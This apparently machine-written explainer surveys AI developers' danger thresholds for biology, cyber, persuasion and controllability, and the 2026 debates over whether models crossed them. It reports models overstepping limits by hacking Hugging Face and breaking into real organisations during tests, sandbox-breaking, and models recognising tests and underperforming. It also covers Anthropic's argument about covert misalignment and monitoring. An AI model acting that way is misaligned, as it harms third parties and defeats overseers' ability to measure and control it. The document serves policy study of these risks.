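# Whether AI Models Are Crossing Danger Thresholds in Biology, Cyber, Persuasion and Controllability

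## What a capability threshold is and how a model is judged against it

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which an AI model could enable severe harm unless someone adds safeguards. The models are general-purpose systems such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, and the harms are on the scale of a deliberate epidemic or an attack that shuts down a country's power supply. Each leading developer publishes a safety framework, a policy that sets out in advance the company's thresholds and what it will do when a model reaches one. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that a model had reached one of their thresholds.

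The disputed thresholds cover four areas: biological weapons, cyber attacks, persuasion, and controllability, or whether people can keep a model within the limits they set. Developers also track how much AI speeds up AI research, because faster research could mean models reach all the other thresholds sooner.

Companies use different names for their thresholds. OpenAI has two levels, High and Critical. A High model significantly widens existing routes to severe harm, while a Critical model opens a new route with no ready precedent. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines severe harm as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) calls its thresholds critical capability levels and adds lower "tracked" levels for harm that is significant but not severe. Anthropic, which makes Claude,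 has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for known weapons and CB-2 for novel ones.

### Ability, propensity and safeguards

A locksmith's ability is her skill at opening locks, which may get her through nearly any front door in town. Her propensity is what she tends to do with that skill, and most locksmiths do not let themselves into strangers' houses. Burglar alarms are a safeguard because they reduce burglaries without changing her skill. Her ability can contribute to a burglary even if nothing is wrong with her propensity. For example, a man might tell her he has lost the keys to a house that is not his, then rob it after she opens the door in good faith.

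Models can lead to harm through misuse or through misalignment, which means departing from what their developers and users intend. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a primer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, draws this distinction throughout. A model that obeys a malicious user can be dangerous without being misaligned, and a misaligned model can be harmless, for example when it breaks a rule in order to be helpful.

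Thresholds in biology, cyber and persuasion mostly concern people misusing a model, so developers ask what the model can do and then what safeguards would hinder a malicious user. For controllability, the worry is that the model itself might cause harm, so developers also consider its propensities, or how it tends to behave. Google, for instance, may accept the risk from a model that can get around basic oversight if the company thinks the model is very unlikely to have the propensities needed to cause harm.

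Safeguards include refusals, filters, monitoring, limits on who gets access, and security against theft. Training a model to refuse questions about pathogens doesn't remove whatever knowledge it has of them. A user who finds the right wording may be able to extract that knowledge, and so may a thief who copies the model and trains the refusals away.

### Thresholds on ability, on risk and on computing power

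A risk threshold is a limit on expected harm, which is the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model raises the yearly chance of a $100 billion cyber attack from 1 in 1,000 to 3 in 1,000. This adds 0.002 × $100 billion, or $200 million, of expected harm a year. If software makers then use the same model to repair their products and the chance falls back to 1 in 1,000, the added harm is zero, even though the model's ability has not changed.

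This gap is the basis of the main theoretical objection to capability thresholds. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes capabilities as sources of risk rather than risks, and argues that the tests behind today's frameworks can show that an ability exists but not how likely or severe the resulting harm would be. Developers use capability thresholds anyway, and a practical reason to do so is that a company can test a model before release but cannot measure how many people want to attack a hospital network or how fast hospitals will patch their software.

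In practice the two kinds of threshold overlap. Google classes its cyber level as a capability threshold, but a model reaches it when it gives enough help with high-impact attacks for "additional expected harm at severe scale", and nobody can apply that definition without estimating a risk. The companies also do not state clearly how much risk they accept. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) rated twelve companies' frameworks against practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and every company scored below 25% on defining its tolerance for risk.

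Legislators have started to set their own figures. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, defines a catastrophic risk as one that could plausibly contribute to more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. OpenAI's financial threshold for severe harm is more than a hundred times higher. A model could therefore pose a catastrophic risk under California law without reaching OpenAI's threshold for severe harm.

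A training-compute threshold is set by the amount of arithmetic used to train a model. This amount is easy to check, but it doesn't measure harm or what the model can do in biology or any other field. Some laws use compute thresholds to define which models they cover. Partly for this reason, OpenAI keeps two documents. The thresholds in its Preparedness Framework do not depend on compute, while its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written for Californian and European law, uses the legal compute thresholds.

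The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* reports that on 30 November 2026 OpenAI suggested that all developers adopt shared thresholds based largely on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Developers would have to show that they have sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. Because perplexity tracks general ability, such a threshold would apply to a very capable model even if no one had shown that it could do a particular dangerous thing.

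### Where the thresholds came from

The first company frameworks date from late 2023. OpenAI announced its Preparedness Framework and a team to run it in a statement for that year's UK AI Safety Summit. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy also dates from 2023, and Google published the first version of its framework on 17 May 2024. At the Seoul AI Safety Summit that month, sixteen developers signed commitments to produce such frameworks, and twelve had done so by the time Stelling and colleagues counted.

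All of them rest on an if-then promise: if a model has capability X, protections Y must be in place, and the company will delay the model if they are not. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, written for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, pointed out that the companies had published their thresholds with little explanation of how they chose them. He proposed that a "tripwire", his word for a capability threshold, should have a plausible route to harm, potential damage in the tens or hundreds of billions of dollars, and a description exact enough to build a test on. It should also call for protections that are hard to put in place, since a company can adopt easy ones right away without a threshold. Karnofsky disclosed that he is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial interest, through her, in both Anthropic and OpenAI.

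His sketch contains six tripwires, two of which concern chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower of these if its advice is as good as a human expert's and gives someone with a college education, some time and money, but no deep expertise, a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. It reaches the upper one if it can raise several states' moderately funded weapons programmes to at least the level of a well-funded team of top experts in 2023. A model reaches one of the two cyber tripwires if it can bring a middling state's remote hacking up to the level of the best intelligence services, and the other if it can dramatically speed up the discovery of valuable new software flaws. The persuasion tripwire is based on how many people change their vote or take some other action per dollar spent, which he suggested comparing with television advertising and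 canvassing in randomised experiments. The sixth tripwire is automated AI research.

Karnofsky thought a biological weapon could plausibly cause trillions of dollars of damage. He considered the argument for very high damage from cyber attacks weaker, and found the harm from persuasion hard to quantify. He also said the best response to a highly persuasive model might be to let everybody use it, since a ban would favour whoever broke it.

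The Carnegie tripwires are not binding, and later versions have replaced the early frameworks. Google's fourth version, numbered 3.1, is dated 17 April 2026. OpenAI uses the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, which tracks biology and chemistry, cyber, and AI self-improvement, but not persuasion. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company considers this version out of date for its current systems, but OpenAI was still rating models High and Critical in November. OpenAI (2026) describes the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach and the newer legal document as applying parts of it.

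A developer can change both the conditions that trigger its promises and the actions it promises to take. Anthropic is on version 3 of its policy, and its *Risk Report* (2026) shows that it has since changed its thresholds for AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. (A risk report is a periodic document in which a developer argues how much risk all its models together pose.) *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, relays a list of complaints from one critic, Nathan Calvin, who holds that version 3 abandoned the company's promise to slow down or stop on its own if it could not give enough assurance about risk.

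### One assessment, step by step

Suppose a company wants to know whether its new model could help a beginner make a known biological weapon.

Setting a capability threshold starts with describing the route to harm, including who the attacker is, what they already have and where they get stuck. CSIS pictures this as a ladder and a gate. The gate is the point at which the harm becomes feasible for a particular attacker. The rungs are the money, materials, skill and access the attacker can bring, and a model may add more. A lone beginner and a state laboratory start at different heights, so the same model can matter a great deal to the first and hardly at all to the second, or the reverse. Analysts may pick the wrong obstacle or forget that defenders react, as banks would to a wave of AI-assisted fraud.

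Then the company writes down the ability that the route requires. Google looks for the minimal set of capabilities a model must have to bring about the harm. Many definitions are based on uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with the model than with the tools they would otherwise use. The amount of uplift depends on which tools are used for comparison. OpenAI compares the model with what was available in 2021, while Google compares it with a world without generative AI. A new model can offer large uplift over either baseline but almost none over a free model from last year. The most common problem at this stage is vague wording. Jackson and colleagues single out "meaningful uplift" as a phrase that identifies the right concern without specifying how much uplift counts.

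The experiment that would come closest to settling the question would give beginners a laboratory and the model, tell them to make and release a biological weapon, and compare them with a group that lacks the model. Nobody is allowed to run it, so testers use proxy tests, which substitute a safe task for the dangerous one. A cheap proxy is a set of multiple-choice questions about laboratory problems. An expensive one has volunteers grow a harmless organism that is about as difficult to handle as a dangerous one. In cyber, testers can have the model attack a cyber range, a simulated network where attacks are safe, or search real software for zero-days, flaws unknown to those who could fix them.

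Proxy tests are better at ruling out a dangerous ability than at confirming one. If making the weapon requires solving the quiz problems and the model cannot solve them, then it cannot guide a beginner to the weapon, so its failure is rule-out evidence. If the model does solve them, the company has learned only that one obstacle is gone. Rule-in evidence, which is strong enough to show that the model has reached the threshold, has to come from a test much closer to the real task. Karnofsky proposed "limit evals" for this purpose, the hardest tests that anyone could in principle run within a year or so. A model that passed them might still lack the dangerous ability in the real world, but he argued that the developer should then assume a strong possibility that the model has it, because no practical test would remain to show otherwise. The most common problem with proxies is saturation, which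 occurs when models score so high that the test no longer separates them, and the developer loses its rule-out evidence before it has built a harder test.

The next step is elicitation, in which testers use prompting, tools, training and a computing budget to bring out the most a model can do. Google says this needs care because other people may put far more effort into drawing out a dangerous ability than the company did. A low score may mean only that the testers stopped early, or that the model recognised the test (evaluation awareness) and performed below its ability.

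Companies use human judgement as well as test scores to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. At OpenAI, an internal panel called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards for a model, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. Google acknowledges that its assessments will often involve some subjective analysis. It also sets "alert thresholds" a little below the critical levels, because a model may become more capable between full assessments. Experts can be wrong. Jackson and colleagues observe that they struggle without earlier data to calibrate against, and such data is usually missing for catastrophes that have never happened. Companies publish the test results and the risk judgement in a system card, the report that accompanies a model.

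A model judged to have crossed a threshold needs safeguards. OpenAI requires them before it releases a High model, along with security controls while the model is in development. A Critical model also needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. In April 2025 OpenAI had not yet specified which safeguards would be sufficient for a Critical model, and it committed to halting further development until it had. Google asks for a safety case, a reasoned argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. The argument may take into account that a rival's public model is just as capable and less well protected. Stelling and colleagues warn that this kind of comparison could lower standards across the industry. A patient attacker may also get past a safeguard that held up in testing.

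### Four statements that news reports run together

When a headline announces that an AI model has become dangerous, the developer may have made any of four claims.

A developer may say that its model has crossed a threshold, a claim that needs rule-in evidence. In *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026), OpenAI said it believes its model Astra meets the Critical threshold for cyber. This means that, with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

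Two weeks earlier, on 18 August, OpenAI had made a weaker claim in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, reporting preliminary evidence that Astra "may meet" the threshold. Whether a developer can rule out that a model has crossed a threshold depends on the tests as well as the model. If the tests have saturated, a developer may be unable to rule it out even for a model well below the threshold. Some definitions count failing to rule out a capability as crossing the threshold. Google's tracked level for stealth and situational awareness, for example, applies as soon as the company cannot rule out that a model would significantly undermine human control. How much proof a developer should need before saying that a model has crossed a threshold, or that it cannot rule this out, is also disputed.

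Under a precautionary designation, the developer treats a model as over the threshold because it cannot rule that out, and puts the safeguards in place. In December 2025 OpenAI applied this approach to models in advance, assuming that new ones could pose a High risk, according to a short Bloomberg item (Coulton, 2025, *OpenAI*). Such a designation does not confirm that a model has crossed the threshold, but it should not be dismissed, since safeguards cost money and annoy customers, and a company has little reason to add them to a model it knows to be well below the threshold.

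The remaining claim is that the model, with its safeguards, is safe to release. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that on 5 November 2026 OpenAI rated GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding and exploiting security flaws, as Critical and released it to a small group of vetted customers. These decisions are compatible because the rating concerns what the model can do, while the release rests on a judgement about risk once the company has restricted who may use it. Either decision can therefore be mistaken while the other is right.

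A claim that a threshold has been met can be about a company's overall progress rather than a particular model. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on 10 November 2026 Anthropic told investors in an amended prospectus that it had met its threshold for AI that doubles the pace of AI progress. Anthropic based this on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models. The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, was dated the day before. In it, Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that this model had not met the threshold. Both statements can be true, but an investor who read only the prospectus could easily have thought it referred to the model already on sale.

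## Four views on whether thresholds are being crossed

People who read the same system cards reach different conclusions. Some believe that dangerous abilities are arriving now, before generally advanced AI. Anthropic holds that its models have reached some lower thresholds but not most of the higher ones, and that safeguards keep present risk low. Sceptics reply that a high test score is weak evidence of real-world danger. Other critics think the companies have worded their thresholds so loosely that nobody can say whether a model has crossed one. The same person can hold more than one of these views. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complains about the loose wording, but he accepts two of Anthropic's three main verdicts on its latest model. He was also alarmed by the first Mythos model.

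### Dangerous abilities are arriving before general ones

In October 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, posted that he expected AI to be capable of "superhuman persuasion well before it is superhuman at general intelligence", and that this might lead to "some very strange outcomes". The University of Birmingham's *Super-persuasive AI* reproduces the post, and Lee (2023) reported it for Fox News the following week in *ChatGPT chief warns of some 'superhuman' skills AI could develop*.

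Altman was claiming that a model might become better than any human at changing minds while it was still mediocre at most jobs, just as a chess program can beat the world champion and do nothing else. In that case, anyone who waited for human-level AI before worrying would have waited too long. He returned to the subject in October 2025, when he told the economist Tyler Cowen why accidental persuasion by AI worries him more than an intentional takeover, in the Conversations with Tyler interview *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025).

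By 2026 people who held this view were pointing mainly to cyber. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos on 7 April, and CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks* reported that the model found and exploited zero-days in every major operating system and web browser without human direction. CSIS took this as a sign that the era of AI that discovers and weaponizes flaws is arriving faster. In *Claude Mythos*, Mowshowitz (thezvi) wrote that giving the model to anyone with a credit card would be "chaos". He contrasted it with GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI held back in 2019 out of general caution and that turned out to be harmless. He argued that with Mythos, Anthropic was responding to a specific harm it could name.

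Some biosecurity specialists expect their field to be next. Jason Hausenloy is policy lead at the Center for AI Safety, which develops tests that the industry uses in virology and other fields. In The Irish Times' *One screw-up ... and we will destroy any remaining trust*, he said he was anticipating "a Mythos moment for AI and Bio". He thought the next year might also bring a real, society-wide bioweapon incident, or a disruption like the one in July, when OpenAI's models hacked the AI company Hugging Face on their own. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also sees cyber as an early example of what other sciences will face. He said in June that the industry had had "the benefit of seeing the window turn on for cyber" and would need to vet users in the sciences too.

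The best argument for this position is that developers may notice a jump in ability later in biology than they did in cyber. Jasper Götting, head of AI research at the testing organisation SecureBio, told the newspaper that a jump in cyber ability is easy to detect, whereas detecting one in biology would typically take slow and costly laboratory experiments. If he is right, a model could make the same kind of leap in biology that Mythos made in cyber, and its developer might not find out for months.

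There are also many people who would use such a model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* cites the 2026 threat assessment in which American intelligence agencies judged that several states probably run active biological and chemical weapons programmes. Researchers at the University of Cambridge found in July that Boko Haram militants had used ChatGPT, Claude and other AI tools for tasks that included designing explosive devices. This is good evidence of demand but weaker evidence of uplift, since Boko Haram was making bombs long before it used chatbots.

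Politicians are also worried about control. After Anthropic admitted that its models had broken into real organisations during tests, Representative Greg Casar of Texas demanded details. His office later complained in a follow-up letter that the company had not fully answered. Casar wanted to know whether the three incidents Anthropic had found in a review of 141,006 test runs were the only ones, and how close a model had come to obtaining funds.

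Ajeya Cotra focuses more on how fast dangerous abilities could arrive than on their order. She works at METR, a research group that measures frontier models' abilities, but took no part in its investigation of Anthropic. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) wrote on 6 November that Anthropic already appeared to have crossed its threshold for dramatically faster progress. She called METR's findings a much bigger update about AI risk than the Hugging Face attack, and warned that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Altman pictured a period when AI would be dangerous in one respect and ordinary in the rest. On Cotra's extrapolation, that period could be very short, leaving little time to learn from the first dangerous ability before the others arrived.

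### Some thresholds are crossed, but present risk is low

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report is the fullest statement of this position. The 186-page report covers events up to 15 July. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a reading of the report for security professionals, notes that Anthropic rated two of four risks higher than before but none above "low".

According to hugobowne's summary in *CB Threat Models*, Anthropic thought Claude Mythos Preview, its April 2026 model, had probably crossed CB-1, the threshold for help with known weapons. It still described the catastrophic risk as "very low but not negligible", a rating that takes into account safeguards such as filters, access controls and security against theft.

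Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), published on 9 November, describes two products built on the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has filters that check for dangerous requests. Organisations have to apply for Mythos, which has looser filters in biology and cyber. When Fable blocks a request, an older model answers instead, either Opus 4.8 for cyber or Opus 5 for biology (Help Net Security, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, 2026). Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocks than with the previous Fable and says the protection is just as robust. On this view, safeguards can improve along with the models, so more capable models are not necessarily more dangerous.

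For misalignment, Anthropic sets out a more formal argument, which thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, goes through claim by claim. Anthropic divides the risk among three kinds of misalignment: the kind it already knows about, a severe hidden kind that would affect a model's behaviour almost everywhere, and a severe hidden kind that would appear only in particular circumstances. For each of them,

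risk = probability that it occurs × expected harm if it does × share of the harm that nobody prevents

and the total is the sum of the three. Suppose, with invented figures, that there is a 5% chance of a hidden flaw that would do $100 billion of damage, and that monitoring would stop all but 1% of it. The flaw then adds 0.05 × $100 billion × 0.01, or $50 million, to the expected harm.

Anthropic argues that each of these numbers is either already small or has been made small. It says its models are bad at acting covertly because they tend to reveal what they are doing in their written reasoning or actions. Severe misalignment that affected nearly everything a model did would therefore probably have been noticed already, and monitoring would probably catch most of the rest. These arguments alone would support a rating of "very low", but Anthropic chose "low" because it had become less certain.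 Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents as the reason for the change. Three weeks earlier, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 had described the alignment risk from Fable 5 as very low.

Multiplying the factors can mislead because one mistake could affect several of them at once. If models were better at hiding than Anthropic believes, they would be more likely to have a hidden flaw, and monitoring would be less likely to stop it. In the invented example, if monitoring caught nothing, the expected harm would rise from $50 million to $5 billion, even with the probability still at 5%. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic concedes in its report that many of its other claims would fail if the models had strong covert abilities.

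The rating of "low" also leaves out cyber attacks. Mowshowitz finds it odd that Anthropic does not include them among the report's core risks, although cyber is where its own models have caused the most alarm. He understands that a cyber attack may not be catastrophic enough on its own to be included, but thinks the company has to deal with the risk anyway.

A rating that depends on safeguards is also only as good as the safeguards in use. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters meant to stop Claude helping with biological weapons did not run on contractors' traffic between May 2025 and April 2026. Anthropic disclosed the gap itself and raised its estimate of the past risk from known weapons. Even if nobody misused those chats, part of the protection behind the low rating was missing for eleven months and the company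 did not notice.

By August, Anthropic was less sure about AI research as well. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that the company believed AI had made its research significantly faster, but had not yet doubled its pace. The November announcement to investors superseded that assessment. Anthropic's position on biology, cyber and misalignment changed little between August and November. It judged that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2 or its upper cyber tier, and again called the risk of unsafe behaviour in high-stakes situations low. The UK AI Security Institute, METR and the firm Frontier Design had tested the model before release.

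Other developers share parts of this outlook. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all vet users who want access to advanced abilities. Dawn Bloxwich, whose team investigates suspicious activity on Google DeepMind's models, told The Irish Times that the same knowledge is used to make bioweapons, antidotes and vaccines, so better medicine will bring some possibility of misuse. OpenAI differs from the general view on cyber, where it believes Astra has reached its highest level.

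### High test scores do not show real-world danger

On 13 April, Bruce Schneier, who has written about computer security for decades, called the launch of Mythos "very much a PR play by Anthropic". He also complained that reporters were "breathlessly repeating" the company's talking points (Security Point Break, *Bruce Schneier Pushes Back on Claude Mythos Cyber Hype*, 2026).

Schneier considers AI already "superhumanly good" at finding, exploiting and patching software flaws, but he objects to concluding from this that attacks are imminent. Patching matters to the argument because software maintainers can use the same models as attackers. Transformer's *AI cyberrisk might be a bit overhyped* presents this hopeful case alongside the worries of Carissa Véliz, a philosopher. She points out that systems this new have no track record, so people may feel safer than they are, and that waiting for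 something to go wrong is a poor plan if the first failure could be very bad.

In *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport argues that Mythos improved on an existing ability rather than gaining a new one, since language models have been finding software flaws for several years. Mythos scored 83.1% on a well-known cyber benchmark, compared with 66.6% for the earlier Opus 4.6, which Newport calls solid incremental progress. He also warns that benchmarks are often narrow and that developers can tune a model to pass them.

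Newport is right that the score alone proves little, but "incremental" may understate the improvement. Mythos failed about half as often as its predecessor, Opus 4.6. If each model's score were its chance of completing each step of an attack, a ten-step attack would succeed about 2% of the time with Opus 4.6 and 16% of the time with Mythos. This is only an illustration, because the benchmark doesn't measure the steps of an attack. But it shows how a modest gain on a test can become a large gain on a long task, though the gain may not help at all if one of the steps is something the test leaves out.

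Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, is more concerned with how exaggeration affects policy. In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, he blames the loudest doomers for making AI companies more powerful than they deserve to be, on the strength of "dubious promises that they have yet to fulfill". He shares their wish to prepare for dangerous AI, but says preparation "needs to start with a realistic assessment of the present". In May he applied this argument to METR's finding that Mythos Preview could complete software tasks that take a person 16 hours. *Misplaced panic over AI progress* (2026), ClawdBytes' digest of his post, describes him arguing against the alarm that followed. The finding concerned software development, and carrying out a cyber attack or growing a virus requires more than that.

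Fouad Matin of OpenAI gave one of the clearest versions of the argument in December 2025, when he explained why the company expected its next models to pose a High cyber risk (Axios, *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says*, 2025). He said models could now work for long periods, which lets them attack by brute force, but that someone would catch such an attack fairly easily in "any defended environment". A company that held this view could sensibly call a model High and still expect it to fail against a well-run bank. This argument has been less reassuring since September, when OpenAI said it believed Astra could break into many well-protected systems.

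In biology, some people who take the danger seriously share this doubt. Steph Guerra, who leads work on AI and biology at the think tank RAND, told The Irish Times that testers cannot follow the process through to a finished weapon. Even if a model can answer every virology question, its user may still ruin the culture in the lab. David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, said scientists had reached no consensus on how much risk AI poses in biology, and that they and policymakers were unprepared for it.

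Attackers' actual use of AI doesn't follow the benchmarks closely either. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report* (2026) describes cases of misuse between December 2025 and August 2026, all involving its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models rather than Mythos. Anthropic sees a more pronounced risk in AI helping throughout an attack than in AI producing ways to exploit software flaws at scale, which worries many commentators. That help lets intruders work faster and on more targets with fewer resources. The report supports the sceptics' point that top scores are a poor guide to harm, but it also means that models that had caused little alarm were already helping criminals.

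### The thresholds are too loosely written to say

Mowshowitz complains that nobody outside Anthropic can tell what a failing result would have looked like. His example is the biology assessment of Mythos 5.2. Anthropic had teams of experts work on difficult scenarios with the model, including one about bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. Graders estimated that the results would have taken 15 working days to reproduce without the model, up from 8.4 days for Opus 5.5. No team's report scored higher than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic concluded that the model had not reached CB-2, its threshold for novel weapons.

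thezvi agrees with that conclusion, but wants to know which higher number would have led to a different one. Anthropic might have changed its verdict at 30 working days, or at 5 out of 10 for feasibility, or at neither. He makes the same complaint about cyber. Anthropic says Mythos 5.2 cannot run a whole cyber operation on its own while inventing new attacks and adapting to keep its foothold, and one of the company's cyber tests is now close to saturated. "What results would have changed Anthropic's mind?" he asks, and where will the threshold be next time?

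He answers that the verdicts are "a function of vibes", meaning that the company gathers a lot of data and then decides how it feels about it. He thinks this leads to good decisions most of the time. The danger is that each model is only a little better than the last, so each time it is reasonable to say that the small improvement has not pushed it over the threshold. A company could go on saying so through a dozen releases, until the model was far past anything it would have accepted at the start.

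Loose wording makes it easier to disagree about whether a model has crossed a threshold. According to hugobowne's summary, a model reaches CB-1 if it can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds make and use weapons with "serious potential for catastrophic damages". An alarmed reader and a sceptical one could agree on every test result and still disagree about whether the help was significant.

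Companies can also rewrite the definitions. In August Mowshowitz wrote that he took safety frameworks "seriously" but no longer "literally". He expected a developer to change a threshold, or find some other way to ignore the result, if a model technically crossed it in a way that looked harmless, and to treat an obviously dangerous model as over the threshold even if it was technically under. Anthropic's new definition of CB-2 worried him because it covers only models that can substitute for scarce human experts and leaves out other ways a model might help someone make a novel weapon. He thinks companies should be able to relax their rules, because otherwise they would never write strict ones. But he wants the rules to be much harder to change than they are now, especially when a release depends on the result.

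Putting a number in the definition helps less than one might hope. Anthropic's threshold for AI research is a doubling of the pace of progress, and Mowshowitz and Cotra both think the company crossed it before saying so. Publishing a number also lets developers aim just below it. Mowshowitz says the field needs better tests, but admits he does not know how to set the cyber threshold correctly.

### Where the disagreement lies

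Much of the argument is about what counts as meaningful help. In the bacteriophage exercise, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without Mythos 5.2. Anthropic's threat researchers would count this as uplift, since they look at how much AI adds to an attacker's speed, scale and depth. But a group with a year to spare may not care about saving two weeks. For such a group, the help is meaningful only if the project would have failed without it.

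A second question is whether success in a test carries over to the real world. This is easier to answer in cyber, where testers can build a copy of a company's network, than in biology, where they cannot let anyone produce a weapon. Even in cyber, the answer depends on whether the copy includes defenders who respond to attacks.

People also disagree about whether to judge a model by what it can do or by what it does. Fable and Mythos are the same model, so anyone who judges by ability has to give them the same verdict. Someone who judges by behaviour can call Fable much safer, but has to trust its filters. The choice matters even more for controllability, because a model may be able to escape its test environment without ever trying to, or may try without being skilled enough to do much harm.

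Tests may also understate what a model can do. The teams who worked with Mythos 5.2 ran into significant operational problems, some of which may have come from the software around the model rather than the model, so a better-equipped team might have done better. Anthropic also found that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 suspected more often than any other recent Claude model that they were being tested. The company acknowledges that this makes their behaviour outside tests harder to predict.

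Finally, the views differ on who bears the burden of proof. Anthropic added its stronger protections to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 because it "could no longer confidently rule out" that the model would help people with basic scientific training make weapons. Newport and Schneier want evidence of danger before anyone raises the alarm. Developers that follow Anthropic's rule will sometimes restrict a model that is not dangerous. They would avoid those false alarms by waiting for proof, but in biology that proof may be an attack.

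## Biology: whether measured help amounts to help with a weapon

Making a biological weapon takes knowledge, laboratory skill, materials and time. Tests of AI models have mostly measured knowledge, and recent models have so much that OpenAI and Anthropic now routinely treat new ones as over their lower biological threshold. But a student with a model still has to learn laboratory work, while a state weapons programme already employs people who can do it and may lack only a rare idea.

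### Who the thresholds cover

The lower thresholds cover helping beginners make known weapons. Anthropic's CB-1 concerns significant help to people with basic technical backgrounds. The September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 gives an undergraduate science degree as an example of such a background. OpenAI's High level is almost the same. Under its Preparedness Framework, a model is High if it gives novices with basic relevant training meaningful help that enables them to create a known biological or chemical threat.

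The upper thresholds are about skilled people and new weapons. A model reaches CB-2 if it could replace one of the few world-leading specialists that a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit. It reaches OpenAI's Critical level if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it could carry out the whole process without human involvement when connected to laboratory equipment. CB-2 doesn't include this second condition.

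Google classifies actors by their resources rather than their expertise. In the September 2025 version of its framework, a model reached the critical level if it helped actors with low to medium resources enough to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale. The definition did not distinguish known biological agents from novel ones.

| Threshold | Who gets the help | What they could make | How much help counts |
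|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI High | Novices with basic relevant training | Known biological or chemical threats | Meaningful help beyond the tools of 2021 |
| OpenAI Critical | Experts, or nobody if the model runs the equipment itself | A highly dangerous new threat, or a regulated known one if the model works alone | Enough to make the weapon possible |
| Anthropic CB-1 | People with basic technical backgrounds | Known weapons with catastrophic potential | Significant help |
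| Anthropic CB-2 | Well-resourced teams | Novel weapons with catastrophic potential | Enough to replace a scarce specialist |
| Google critical level (2025 wording) | Actors with low to medium resources | Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Enough to add expected harm on a severe scale |

The rows leave out a well-funded team of experts working on a known agent. Such a team is too skilled for CB-1, and its agent isn't novel enough for CB-2. Presumably the companies think it needs little help. But a model that cut the work from three years to one would matter to the team's enemies, and neither of Anthropic's thresholds would cover that help.

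Anthropic has also changed its definition of CB-2. In April 2026, according to hugobowne's notes on the Mythos Preview card, it covered significant help to threat actors, such as moderately funded teams with expert backing, in making weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19. The August risk report uses the newer wording about replacing scarce experts. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' policies, lists that wording in version 3.3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which was in use by May.

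Under the new wording, a weapon no longer has to be worse than COVID-19 to count, but the model's help has to substitute for a world-class specialist. Significant help used to be enough. In the June card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that the model had not reached CB-2, but called this a much less clear judgement than for earlier models. It also thought that the model without its safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". That finding would have met the April definition's requirement for help, leaving open only how destructive the weapons could be. It doesn't meet the new requirement for help, because a team can gain a great deal from a model and still need the specialist.

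### The verdicts so far

The record starts in May 2025, when Anthropic put Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards as a precaution. In July OpenAI also took a precaution, treating ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that could carry out tasks on a computer, as High in biology, although it had no definitive evidence that the product could help a novice cause severe harm.

OpenAI has since given the same label to much cheaper models. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), dated 9 July, lists all three models in that family as High in biology and chemistry, including Luna, the least expensive. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Updates* repeats the designation for that month's versions of Sol and Luna. The label is useful for deciding on safeguards, but because it covers both the flagship and the budget model, it does little to show which is more dangerous.

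Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from known weapons from "very low" in April to "low, but still not negligible" in the Mythos 5.1 card of 1 September. In April, it rated the risk from novel weapons as low, with substantial uncertainty, even if it released Mythos Preview to everyone. Webull reported that the August risk report rated both risks low and stressed the uncertainty about novel weapons. Anthropic judged that neither Mythos 5.1 nor Mythos 5.2, released in November, had reached CB-2.

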